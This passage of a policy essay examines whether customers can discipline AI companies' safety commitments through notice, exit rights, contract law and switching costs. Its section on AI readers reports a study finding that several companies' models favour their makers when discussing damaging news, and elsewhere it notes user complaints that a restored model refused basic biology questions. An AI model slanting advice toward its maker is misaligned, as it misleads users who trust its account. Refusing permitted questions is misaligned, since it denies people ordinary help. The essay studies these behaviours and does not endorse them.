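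The company could respond by treating those customers better than the rest. Anthropic's change to its consumer terms did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to developers who paid to build on its models. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this, since businesses often handle confidential data and have separate contracts. But the exemption left the customers most likely to have lawyers with no reason to object on their own behalf. Similarly, consumers who read the notice carefully could use the switch to protect their own chats and stay, which put no pressure on Anthropic to protect the chats of people who hadn't read it.

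Safety commitments are harder to divide among customers than privacy commitments. A company can't easily test a model for dangerous abilities for one customer and skip the test for another, because both use the same model. If a bank made the test a condition of staying, every other customer would benefit too. This makes the informed-minority argument stronger for safety testing than for privacy.

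Even a bank that reads the notice will object only if it cares about a safety test the company has dropped. Gillette, a legal scholar whom Bakos and colleagues discuss, warned that buyers who read contracts may have different preferences from buyers who don't. A bank's lawyers will probably read an AI company's notice for changes to liability, confidentiality and reliability. They may understand that the company has stopped testing whether its model can help people make biological weapons, and decide that this is not the bank's problem. If a customer does object, the company can offer a discount or better terms on something else, which costs less than restoring the commitment.

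Journalists and watchdogs can inform the public without being customers themselves. They may be more useful than a few careful buyers, because one widely read article can reach people who would never open a notice, and can include what the notice leaves out. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that concern for reputation might discipline sellers even when buyers' reading does not, and that their data could not test this. But publicity only works if the audience acts on it. xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying even after the Midas Project had publicised the breach.

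People who learn of a change late may also be less willing to complain if they have technically agreed to it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how people respond to contracts formed through fraud. The studies found that clauses people hadn't read when they signed still had a significant, harmful effect on them when they later discovered the deception. An unread safety notice, though not fraudulent, could similarly help a company by letting it tell angry customers that they accepted the change.

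### Whether customers would act on safety

There is little direct evidence on whether customers consider a company's safety conduct when they choose an AI provider. Surveys of chatbot users have mostly asked about privacy, where people's actions often don't match their stated concerns. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). At least four in five rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, but the researchers found a stark disconnect between users' concerns and their behaviour.

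A survey that asked people whether they would leave a company for weakening its safety commitments would probably overstate how many would. Answering yes commits them to nothing, and many people like to think they would leave. A company could learn more by telling a random half of its customers about a change in plain language and comparing cancellations in the two groups over the following months. It would have little reason to publish the result, particularly if hardly anybody left. Mass departures give outsiders some evidence of what customers do, but they usually follow a news story that reached far more people than an ordinary notice would.

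### AI assistants as readers

If the main obstacle is the work of reading and understanding notices, an AI assistant could do most of that work. Customers could ask an assistant to check every notice, compare the old and new texts, and report only the changes they care about. This could substantially raise the share of customers who learn of a change, at very little cost. But many people would use an assistant made by the company that sent the notice.

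In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down their makers' controversies. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

The study measured how much a company's models favoured their own maker. Some models may be more favourable than others in general, and some stories are less damaging, so the researchers compared the models' treatment of their maker with their treatment of other companies and with how other companies' models treated the same stories. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means the models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

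| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The researchers found strong evidence of favouritism for the first four companies and none for the other three. On the judges' scale of 1 to 5, xAI's figure is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A user probably wouldn't notice OpenAI's difference in a single conversation, but it could matter across millions.

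Some of the answers were about whether to stay with the company. In one example, Finke and Casper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and asked how to change their own dealings with the company. Claude advised them to keep their subscription. That may well be sensible advice, and they chose this example because it was unusually favourable. But a customer deciding whether to leave over a safety commitment would ask the same kind of question.

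Finke and Casper could not tell why the favouritism occurs. The companies might have trained it in, deliberately or by accident, or the models might have developed it on their own. At all four companies where they found it, the newest model they tested showed the least favouritism. This could mean that favouritism is declining, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. They did not test how models summarise policy changes. Asking an assistant to quote the old and new wording side by side may leave it less room to present a change favourably.

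Users can also run the notice through a rival company's model, or compare the answers of two models. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use systems from more than one company, or none, for politically charged work. A watchdog could run these checks once for each new policy and publish the results, so that customers wouldn't each have to. But customers would still have to care enough about the change to leave. Marotta-Wurgler's shoppers read one-sided terms and bought the software anyway, which suggests that many customers would stay.

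## What counts as a right to leave

Some customers who read a notice will object to the change and decide to leave. Nearly all of them can stop using the service, but an exit right would let them do so without penalty.

A basic right to cancel lets a customer leave for any reason, but they may lose what they have already paid. An opt-out lets a customer refuse one change and keep the service, as Claude users could when Anthropic began training on consumers' chats. Some companies have also let customers keep their old terms for a while. Google once let businesses that bought its G Suite office software object within thirty days if a change to certain terms would seriously harm them. The old terms then applied until the customer's current subscription period ended.

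Most customers would rather keep the old terms than leave, because leaving means finding another supplier. But a company can keep old terms for one customer only if those terms can differ between customers, as prices can. A safety test covers everyone who uses the model, so a hospital that could insist on the old safety commitment would have a veto over the company's policy. Few companies would give every subscriber a veto, so the realistic remedy for a changed safety commitment is to let customers leave.

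A usable exit right has four parts: no termination penalty, a refund of prepaid fees, enough time to move, and the return of the customer's data in a form another supplier can use. A right that lapsed after a week would mainly help customers who could have left easily anyway.

The refund affects the company's incentives as well as the customer's finances. Suppose a customer pays $240 for a year, and the company weakens a safety commitment after four months. If the customer stops using the service in protest and gets no refund, the company keeps the $160 for the remaining eight months and no longer pays for the customer's computing. Until the renewal date, it earns more from the protester than from a similar customer who stays. With a refund, it loses the $160 immediately.

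### Changing a contract without the other side

Most companies reserve the right to change their consumer contracts unilaterally. Becher and Benoliel examined 500 online contracts for *Sneak In Contracts*, which Keren reviewed for the legal journal Jotwell in 2020. Of these, 472 explicitly gave the company that right. Of the 479 contracts with any clause about changes, only 5% to 6% included a promise to tell consumers that the terms had changed, and none included a promise to tell them what had changed.

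These clauses raise an old problem in contract law. Each side of a contract must commit to something, and a company that can alter or withdraw any part of its promise whenever it likes has arguably committed to nothing. Courts call such a promise *illusory*. The draft *Restatement of the Law Consumer Contracts* (2019), by an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars called the American Law Institute, summarises how American courts decide these cases. In one of its examples, a cruise line takes a deposit but reserves the right to cancel the booking at any time, for any reason, without compensation. Under the draft rule, the cruise line can't enforce the contract against the passenger.

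Courts often avoid this result by reading a limit into the clause. For example, if a company reserves the right to change any or all of its terms, a court can save the contract by assuming that the company must use this power in good faith. Courts have not been consistent, though, and according to Keren many still hold that a unilateral right to modify makes an agreement illusory.

The doctrine mostly helps customers who want to escape a term, such as mandatory private arbitration. A ruling that a safety promise was empty would hardly help a customer who wants to hold the company to it. Under the draft, a customer might be able to enforce an illusory promise even though the company could not, but the customer would first have to show that the promise was part of the contract.

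### From a web page to an email

The leading case on silent changes to contracts is the Ninth Circuit's *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), also called *Douglas v. Talk America*. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America then took over that business and added new charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. It posted the new contract on its website but, according to Douglas, never told him. He paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site, and he used the service for four more years.

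The court held that the new terms did not bind Douglas. A revised contract is only an offer, and a customer can't accept an offer without knowing about it. The judges pointed out that without notice, Douglas would have had to check the contract every day and compare every word with his old copy.

A company can satisfy this requirement without ensuring that users read the notice. In March 2026, the same court decided *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, a case about tracking devices that stalkers had allegedly misused. Tile had emailed its users in October 2023 that it was updating its terms and that using its apps from 26 November would mean agreeing to them. One plaintiff found the email months later in a spam folder, and another said she had never seen it. Both had used the app after the deadline, and the court held that this was enough, even though the email did not say that the arbitration clause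 was changing.

Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* criticises the court for ignoring both what Tile's earlier terms said about amendments and the many reasons an email might never reach a user. The decision sets no precedent, and the court said a mass email would not always be enough. But the decision suggests that an AI company could send a vague email and treat a customer's next conversation with the chatbot as agreement.

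Other courts have been stricter. The supermarket chain Safeway emailed members of its rewards programme about new terms, but a court refused to enforce them because Safeway had not proved that customers saw or agreed to them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Addition of Arbitration Provision to Terms Not Binding Without Consumers Clear Agreement* (2025). The photo-hosting company Photobucket emailed its old users about new terms that allowed it to use their pictures for AI. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reports that leaving an account open did not count as continued use and so did not bind users to the new terms. One plaintiff still had to go to arbitration because she had joined under terms that included a warning that the company could impose new ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy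 Suit* (2026).

In all these cases, customers were trying to avoid new terms. None of them won a right to leave with a refund.

### What the Restatement requires

The Institute's members approved the final Restatement in 2022, and it appeared in 2024. It is not itself law, but courts can adopt its rules, and Arizona's Supreme Court adopted the one on modification in Justice Lopez's opinion in *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union* (2023). In the version that the court quoted, a company that wants to change a standard term in an ongoing consumer contract must meet four conditions:

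1. The consumer receives reasonable notice of the new term and a reasonable chance to review it.
2. The consumer receives a reasonable chance to reject the new term and continue under the old one, and is told of this choice.
3. The consumer receives notice that staying without rejecting the term counts as accepting it.
4. The consumer then agrees, or continues to use the service after the rejection period without objecting.

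These conditions give consumers a right to keep the old terms. A company can instead offer them a chance to leave, but only if the original contract set up that procedure and leaving would not involve "unreasonable cost, loss of value, or personal burden". Justice Lopez explained that when either side can end the relationship at any time, a business must be able to stop serving a customer who refuses its new terms.

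In the 2019 draft's examples, leaving is unreasonable if a customer must pay an early termination fee, or has bought home security cameras that would lose much of their value without the streaming service that goes with them. But a free photo-sharing site that switches to personalised advertising can ask its users to accept the change or delete their accounts, even though deleting an account is inconvenient. By this standard, most chatbot subscribers could probably leave without unreasonable cost, as long as they got their money back. Someone who had bought a device that worked only with one company's model would be more like the camera owner.

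Offering customers a right to leave doesn't always free a company from a promise. Under the same rule, the company must propose the change in good faith, and the change must not undermine a promise that was part of the basis of the bargain. In another of the draft's examples, a company agrees to plough a driveway for $100 after each snowfall for six months. Two months later, it raises the price to $150 and offers to let the customer cancel. The new price does not bind the customer, because the original contract was meant to protect against such an increase.

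The drafters supported their rule with a study of 86 court cases up to 2015. In 46 of them, courts enforced a change after considering both the notice and the chance to reject the change or leave. The courts found both adequate in 45 of these cases and found the notice adequate in the remaining one. In 32 cases, courts refused to enforce a change, and in 22 of those, either the notice or the chance to reject the change was missing.

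McCoy (2025) objects that the Restatement relies on notices even though its own drafters think notices don't work. Two of the three drafters are Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, whose research on contracts and unread licences is discussed earlier. In *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler largely concede the point. They wanted courts to rely less on disclosure but acknowledge that they had limited success.

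### Four statutory rights

Some laws give customers clearer rights than American contract doctrine does. The table compares four of them.

| Law | What triggers the right | Notice | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CARD Act (credit cards) | A significant change to the card's terms | 45 days | Reject many changes and pay off the balance on protected terms; higher interest generally can't apply to existing balances |
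| EU electronic communications code, Article 105 (mainly phone and internet contracts) | Any change to the contract, unless it only benefits the customer, is purely administrative and harmless, or is required by law | At least one month | Leave without further cost, apart from paying for any subsidised phone they keep |
| EU digital content directive, Article 19 (consumer digital services) | A change to the service that harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way | Reasonable advance notice | Leave free of charge within 30 days, with a refund of prepaid fees, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version |
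| EU Data Act (cloud services) | None; the customer may switch for any reason | Up to two months, from the customer | Move to another provider, normally within 30 days, and retrieve data for at least 30 days after that |

The CARD Act depends on separating old transactions from new ones. A bank can charge the old interest rate on last month's purchases and a higher one on next month's. The telecoms rule lets customers leave after a broad range of changes, but only changes to the contract. Under the digital content directive, a change to the service can be enough even if the contract stays the same. The right to leave under the Data Act doesn't depend on a change, so a customer doesn't have to prove that anything has become worse.

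Some of these rules are changing. The Data Act's switching rules began to apply on 12 September 2025, and from 12 January 2027 providers will no longer be allowed to charge for the switching process. But the Act does not clearly ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and these may matter more than switching charges to a customer with a large annual commitment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter duties for custom-made services and smaller providers under contracts signed before the rules applied. In January 2026, it proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the telecoms code.

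Regulators do not seem to publish regular counts of how many customers use these rights, so it is hard to tell how much the rights deter companies. Even if they did, a low number could mean either that few customers knew about the right or that companies avoided changes that would drive customers away.

### Who pays for free exit

*Exit from Contract* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes exit as one of the most powerful consumer protections, because it frees people from bad deals and keeps businesses honest. But it also notes that consumers often choose to be locked in because they get other benefits in return. Some of these customers would pay more if leaving were always free.

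For example, suppose an AI company charges $25 a month, or $240 for a year paid in advance. Annual subscribers save $60, and the company gets more predictable income. If annual subscribers could leave at any time with a refund for the unused months, nobody would have much reason to choose the monthly plan, and the company would probably withdraw the discount. A customer who never intended to leave would then pay $60 more a year for a right they didn't use.

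An exit right that applies only when the company weakens a safety commitment should cost much less. The company can avoid refunds by keeping its promise, and its annual customers remain bound by their contracts until it breaks that promise, so it could still offer most of the discount.

However, some customers would use the safety change as an excuse to leave. If a rival had halved its prices since January, many annual subscribers would welcome a refund whether or not they cared about biological weapons, and the company couldn't tell why each of them was leaving. This would strengthen the threat of exit, because more customers would leave than the few who cared about the commitment. But it might also lead a company to keep an outdated safety test, because removing it would release thousands of customers from their contracts.

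Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also argue that the rules on exit penalties fit the problem badly, partly because markets increasingly have their own solutions, such as a rival offering to pay a new customer's termination fee. They find that loyalty rewards are as powerful and as harmful as exit penalties. An AI company could easily get around an exit right that covered fees but not lost rewards. It could abolish its cancellation fee and give customers credits that grow every year and disappear if they leave.

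### The FTC and retroactive changes

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices even when no customer sues. In February 2024 it warned AI companies about loosening their data practices and telling consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms, as Security Boulevard reported in *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), a material change that applies retroactively to data requires consumers' affirmative consent.

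The FTC's precedent was its case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. The agency charged the company with changing its privacy policy, without notice or consent, so that it could share customers' data. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out the data.

It is less clear how actively the FTC would enforce this position now. Under the Trump administration, it has removed several posts about AI published under its previous leadership, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses*. But the 2024 warning was guidance based on the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and that ban remains in force. A future case would depend more on the commissioners' priorities than on whether the warning is still online.

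The argument about retroactive changes is harder to apply to safety commitments. Customers who handed over their data under an old privacy policy can't take it back, so loosening the policy affects data they have already given up. Loosening a testing rule usually affects future models, and customers can stop paying before those models are released.

The rule against deception is more promising. Loeb & Loeb note that it would be deceptive for a company to tell consumers it will inform them of material changes and then not do so. A company that promised its customers ninety days' notice of changes to its safety framework and didn't give it might therefore have to answer to the FTC. This would give the promise some outside support, but the agency would probably have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions, and those customers still wouldn't get a refund.

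### What AI companies offer their customers

In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI promised to notify users by email or in the product at least 30 days before changes that would materially harm them. Other changes took effect as soon as the company posted them. Users who disagreed had to stop using the service, and OpenAI did not refund payments unless the law required it. Anthropic also treated continued use as acceptance and generally gave no refunds. Google promised reasonable advance notice of material changes, except for new features and in urgent situations, and told users who disagreed to remove their content and stop using its services.

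So consumers could stop, with some notice, but did not have the kind of exit right described above. The companies had more generous rules for some events. OpenAI applied price increases only from the next renewal, so annual subscribers kept the old price until their paid year ended. It also promised to refund unused fees if it discontinued a service. It could have made a similar promise to cover any weakening of its safety framework.

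Business customers had somewhat better protection. OpenAI generally did not apply updated business terms to order forms that both sides had already signed, so those customers could keep the old terms for a time. Anthropic's changes to its commercial terms normally took effect after 30 days, and customers could end the agreement at any time. Google Cloud had similar arrangements. But a customer who ends an agreement may still have to pay the amount it committed to spend, and none of these standard terms entitled a customer to a refund if the company weakened its safety framework. Large customers can negotiate for such a refund.

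### Would a weaker safety framework trigger anything?

AI companies usually keep their safety frameworks separate from their customer terms, so a company can rewrite its framework without changing anything the customer agreed to. The Restatement's rules on notice and rejection would then not apply, because they cover only changes to the contract.

A customer could argue that the framework was part of the contract. Courts have usually treated privacy policies this way, though many lawyers once regarded them as mere statements of company practice. In the decisions that Bar-Gill and colleagues collected, courts treated the policies as contractual seven times as often as not. A critic who counted the cases again put the ratio at four to one.

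But companies use privacy policies to obtain customers' consent to the use of their data, and nobody has to consent to a safety framework. Anthropic also describes its framework as voluntary. The argument would be stronger if a company had used a particular safety promise to win a sale. An earlier Arizona decision that Justice Lopez discusses allows a court to give effect to a spoken assurance from the negotiations even if it contradicts the standard contract. A hospital that had bought a service because a salesperson promised certain safety tests might have a better case than someone who had read the framework online. The hospital would still have trouble showing a loss if the service worked as well as before.

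The European rules don't fill this gap. Article 105 would not normally cover a chatbot subscription. Article 19 does cover consumer digital services, but dropping a test for dangerous biological knowledge does not make a chatbot worse for its users. Some consumers might even be able to leave with a refund if a company added a strict new safeguard that made the chatbot refuse many legitimate requests, but not if the company removed that safeguard.

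The customer who paid $240 in January therefore has few options when the company weakens its framework on 1 May. In the United States, they can turn off automatic renewal and use the service until the end of December, or stop using it immediately and lose the $160 they paid for the remaining months. In the EU, the result is probably the same, because the fourteen-day period for withdrawing from an online purchase has expired and Article 19 doesn't apply.

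A European business would do better under the Data Act, which is likely to cover most hosted AI models. It could give two months' notice on 1 May, finish moving by 31 July and retrieve its data until at least 30 August. If it had paid $240,000 for the year, its contract would determine whether it got back the $100,000 for the last five months.

A company could solve the refund problem by adding a clause to its customer terms that lets customers cancel within ninety days if the company materially weakens its safety framework, and recover the unused part of their fee. A company with a million subscribers who had each paid $240 for the year, and were on average halfway through it, would refund $2.4 million if 2% of them claimed and $12 million if 10% did. The clause would also need to specify who decides whether a change is a weakening. People could reasonably disagree about Anthropic's July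 2026 revision of its threshold for AI research, for example, and a company that judged such cases itself would rarely decide that it owed refunds.

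## What it costs to leave an AI provider

Even with a refund, a departing customer has to choose another AI provider, move their work there and learn how the new model behaves. If the trouble of switching outweighs their concern about the safety change, they will probably stay, and the company can ignore their threat to leave.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace switching costs to investments that a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with another.

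| Kind of cost | Example with an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Money and contracts | Prepaid fees, committed spending, loyalty credits |
| Learning | Knowing how to phrase requests so that the model handles them well |
| Data | Saved chats, and what the assistant remembers about the user |
| Compatibility | Software, prompts and tests written for one company's model |
| Network effects | Colleagues who share a workspace, or add-ons built for the most popular assistant |
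| Habit | Opening the same app every morning |

Customers bear some switching costs only once. Someone who has learned to use both Claude and ChatGPT can go back and forth without relearning either, but a business that moves its software to a rival and later returns may have to pay for both moves. Network effects depend on what other people do. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of telephone networks, which become more useful to each user as more people join. Network effects are weaker for chatbots, because a person can use Claude even if all their friends use ChatGPT. However, a team that shares a workspace would have to move together.

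In the simplest model of switching costs, a customer buys the same service two years running. Suppose the service costs any seller $100 a year to provide, and the customer would lose $30 by changing seller. In the second year the existing seller can charge almost $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 wouldn't save the customer money. Sellers foresee this, so in the first year they compete for the customer by cutting the price to $70. The customer pays $200 in total, just as if switching were free. Klemperer thinks customers usually do worse than this in practice, partly because sellers don't compete away all the profit they expect to make later.

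A safety promise could follow the same pattern. A company could make a generous promise while competing for customers, then weaken it once those customers would lose something by leaving. A customer who would lose $30 by leaving will put up with any weakening that bothers them less than losing the $30.

But an AI company has one safety framework for everybody, and new customers have not yet invested anything in it. While the company is growing fast, it can't easily take advantage of existing customers without deterring new ones. Klemperer explains that when firms must charge old and new customers the same price, those with the most existing customers tend to charge more, because they have relatively little to gain from winning new ones. By the same reasoning, new customers will protect existing ones less as an AI company's growth slows.

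### Estimating the cost from people's choices

Researchers usually can't observe switching costs directly, so they infer them from what people do. If a customer stays with one seller when another would be $300 better for them, either leaving would cost them at least $300 or they haven't noticed the better offer. But it is hard to tell these cases from one where the customer likes the first seller more. Farrell and Klemperer mention a study of breakfast cereal that estimated households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

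Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, had better data, because a large employer had replaced its insurance plans and required its employees to choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in their plan, although prices had changed considerably. Handel could compare what employees chose when they had to choose with what they chose when they could keep their plan by doing nothing. New employees, who had no existing plan, provided another comparison.

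The main plans came from the same insurer and covered the same doctors, so employees could switch between them without changing doctors. For some employees, the price changes made one plan worse than another however healthy or ill they turned out to be. Only about one in nine of those in the worse plan had left it a year later.

Handel then modelled each household's choice using its likely medical bills, its attitude to risk and the prices of the plans. In the model, a household moves only if

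value of the new plan − value of the old plan > switching cost.

If half the households that would gain $2,000 by switching do switch, the typical switching cost is roughly $2,000. Handel estimated an average cost of around $2,000 per year, which is high given that switching means filling in a form.

Much of this apparent cost was probably inattention. The Incidental Economist's *Adverse selection at every turn* describes Handel's finding as inertia, or a bias towards the status quo. Sellers can profit from inertia whether it reflects inattention or a real cost of switching. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates that inertia on California's insurance exchange was equivalent to 44% of the average premium, and that premiums would fall by 13.2% without it.

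The cause of inertia does matter for advance notice, which can prompt customers to reconsider a subscription they had stopped thinking about but doesn't reduce the work of rewriting their software. An AI company could reduce inertia further by copying the employer Handel studied, for example by ending any subscription that the customer doesn't actively renew after the company weakens a safety commitment, though few companies would want to do that.

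### Consumers

Consumers can move their data fairly easily. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their past conversations. Users can also import memories into Claude by asking their old assistant to write out what it remembers about them and pasting in the answer. They may not be able to recreate their old projects or connections to other apps in the new assistant, but someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails could probably move in an afternoon.

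Habit may matter more. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study of television viewing which suggested that 72% of viewers acted as if changing channels were hard, even though they only had to press a button. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for chatbot subscribers, and the best data on demand for AI models leave out people who use the ChatGPT app.

A consumer who already uses two assistants loses less by dropping one, since they already know how to use the other. Free versions make it cheap to use two, but they also weaken the threat of leaving, because a subscriber can cancel in protest and keep using the free version. If someone who has never paid leaves, the company loses a possible future subscriber but hardly any current profit, and it no longer pays for their computing.

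So consumers as a group could leave quickly if something made them want to, as many did in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT. Most of them probably stay mainly because they don't think about leaving.

### Developers

Developers who build software on AI models pay by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to hundreds of models through a single connection and publishes how much people use each one.

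In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Developers took up good new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mainly took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious drop in the use of rivals' models. Claude also kept its customers even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin finds this loyalty puzzling because switching appears so easy. Developers may have liked qualities that the benchmark didn't measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude.

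All four popular apps that Fradkin examined used a mixture of models. This doesn't show that individual developers had a second supplier ready, because thousands of people use the same app and may choose different models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual firms from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the firms were only trying out the other models. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were from OpenAI, so a firm that used two models often still had only one supplier.

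The leading provider on OpenRouter changed often. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50% in early 2025, Google later passed 40%, and xAI also led for a time. The ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. Developers clearly can switch, at least when they get a better or cheaper model. It is less clear that they would switch to a similar model for the sake of a safety test. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually young companies with a strong interest in coding. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter's share of the market at just under 1%.

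Services like OpenRouter make it easier to switch providers because a developer can send requests to a different model without writing a new connection, or name a fallback in case the first model is unavailable. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, so a developer who buys $100,000 of credits a year pays about $5,500, partly for the ability to leave a provider. But a routing service can't ensure that a prompt tuned to Claude works as well on Gemini, so the developer still has to test the answers, especially in software where a small change of format can cause a failure.

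Developers have to do much of this testing even if they stay. They can usually pin their software to a dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly, but the provider eventually retires that version. Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Suppose a developer would spend $30,000 on testing and rewriting to move to a rival, and would then save $10,000 a year. The move would take three years to pay for itself. If the provider retires the old model and the developer would have to spend $20,000 to adopt its successor anyway, moving to the rival costs only $10,000 more and pays for itself in one year.

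Developers can therefore leave a company most easily when it retires a model. If the company weakens its safety framework just after they have moved to its latest model, leaving would mean losing what they invested in the move. A notice period that began before the retirement would let them consider both changes together.

### Large firms

A large firm faces the same technical obstacles and several administrative ones. Before it can use a new supplier, its staff may have to negotiate a contract, check how the supplier handles confidential data and get a security team's approval. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study which found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing suppliers, even when the researcher controlled for other reasons to prefer those suppliers.

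Firms seem reluctant to replace an AI supplier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys in which only 11% of enterprise teams had changed their model provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

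These figures fit together because spending was growing and firms were adding suppliers. The average firm's spending rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years. If a firm had given the whole increase to a new supplier, the old supplier's share would have fallen to 64% with no loss of revenue. A large customer can therefore put pressure on a company without a difficult migration, by leaving its existing work in place and giving the next project to a rival.

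More firms may now have a rival provider they can switch to. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports that organisations use seven AI models on average and that 52% combine several of them. The figures come from F5, which sells technology for managing traffic to multiple models, and they don't show how many of the seven could replace one another.

A spending commitment can tie a firm to one supplier, but that supplier may sell more than one company's AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services alongside models from other companies. A firm that has promised to spend $10 million with one of these clouds may be able to stop using Claude there and still meet its commitment, which it couldn't do if it had made the same promise directly to Anthropic.

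Large firms can also act quickly on a term that affects them. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Microsoft had restricted the model. Anthropic required data to be stored for at least 30 days, and flagged content for up to two years. Microsoft could object to one model without giving up all of Anthropic's products. But its objection concerned data handling, which directly affected its own business.

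### Nineteen days without Fable

A US government order in June 2026 unexpectedly tested how well Anthropic's customers could manage without its best models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day.

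Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying, testing or piloting the model when they lost access to it (quoted in CXM, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) advises customers to consider how deeply they have built such models into their operations and what they need to do to keep working.

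Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers moved to a rival. Most customers probably didn't have to, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if customers had to replace a supplier they had used for years.

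Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, with new safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. Others objected to a plan to limit how much of their subscription they could use on it, and Anthropic extended full access for paying subscribers until 12 July. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

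By August, some businesses were leaving Fable because of its price and switching to cheaper models from OpenAI and Chinese companies, according to 24 Канал's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* (2026). None of these complaints or departures was about weak safeguards, and some users were unhappy that the safeguards had become stricter.

The withdrawal may still have made later threats to leave more believable. A hospital that sets up a second supplier in case a government switches off the first can also switch to it if the first weakens a safety commitment. By then, the hospital will already have paid most of the cost of moving.

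### Whether there is somewhere better to go

A customer who leaves over safety needs to find a safer company whose models are good enough for their work, though they have more companies to choose from than they used to. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is roughly like going from a market split equally between two companies to one split among five. But Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 within many kinds of work, including programming, so a customer with a particular job may have only two or three serious options.

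It is much harder to tell which provider is safer. Some public tests measure how models behave, such as MASK, which tests how often a model lies. These tests are better for comparing models than for comparing companies, since two of xAI's models scored quite differently on MASK.

Such tests help someone who wants a model that does honest work, but they don't show whether a company checks if its models could help make biological weapons, protects them from theft or would delay a release if it found a serious danger. Comparisons of safety frameworks, like the one by Stelling and colleagues, cover more of these subjects but score what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

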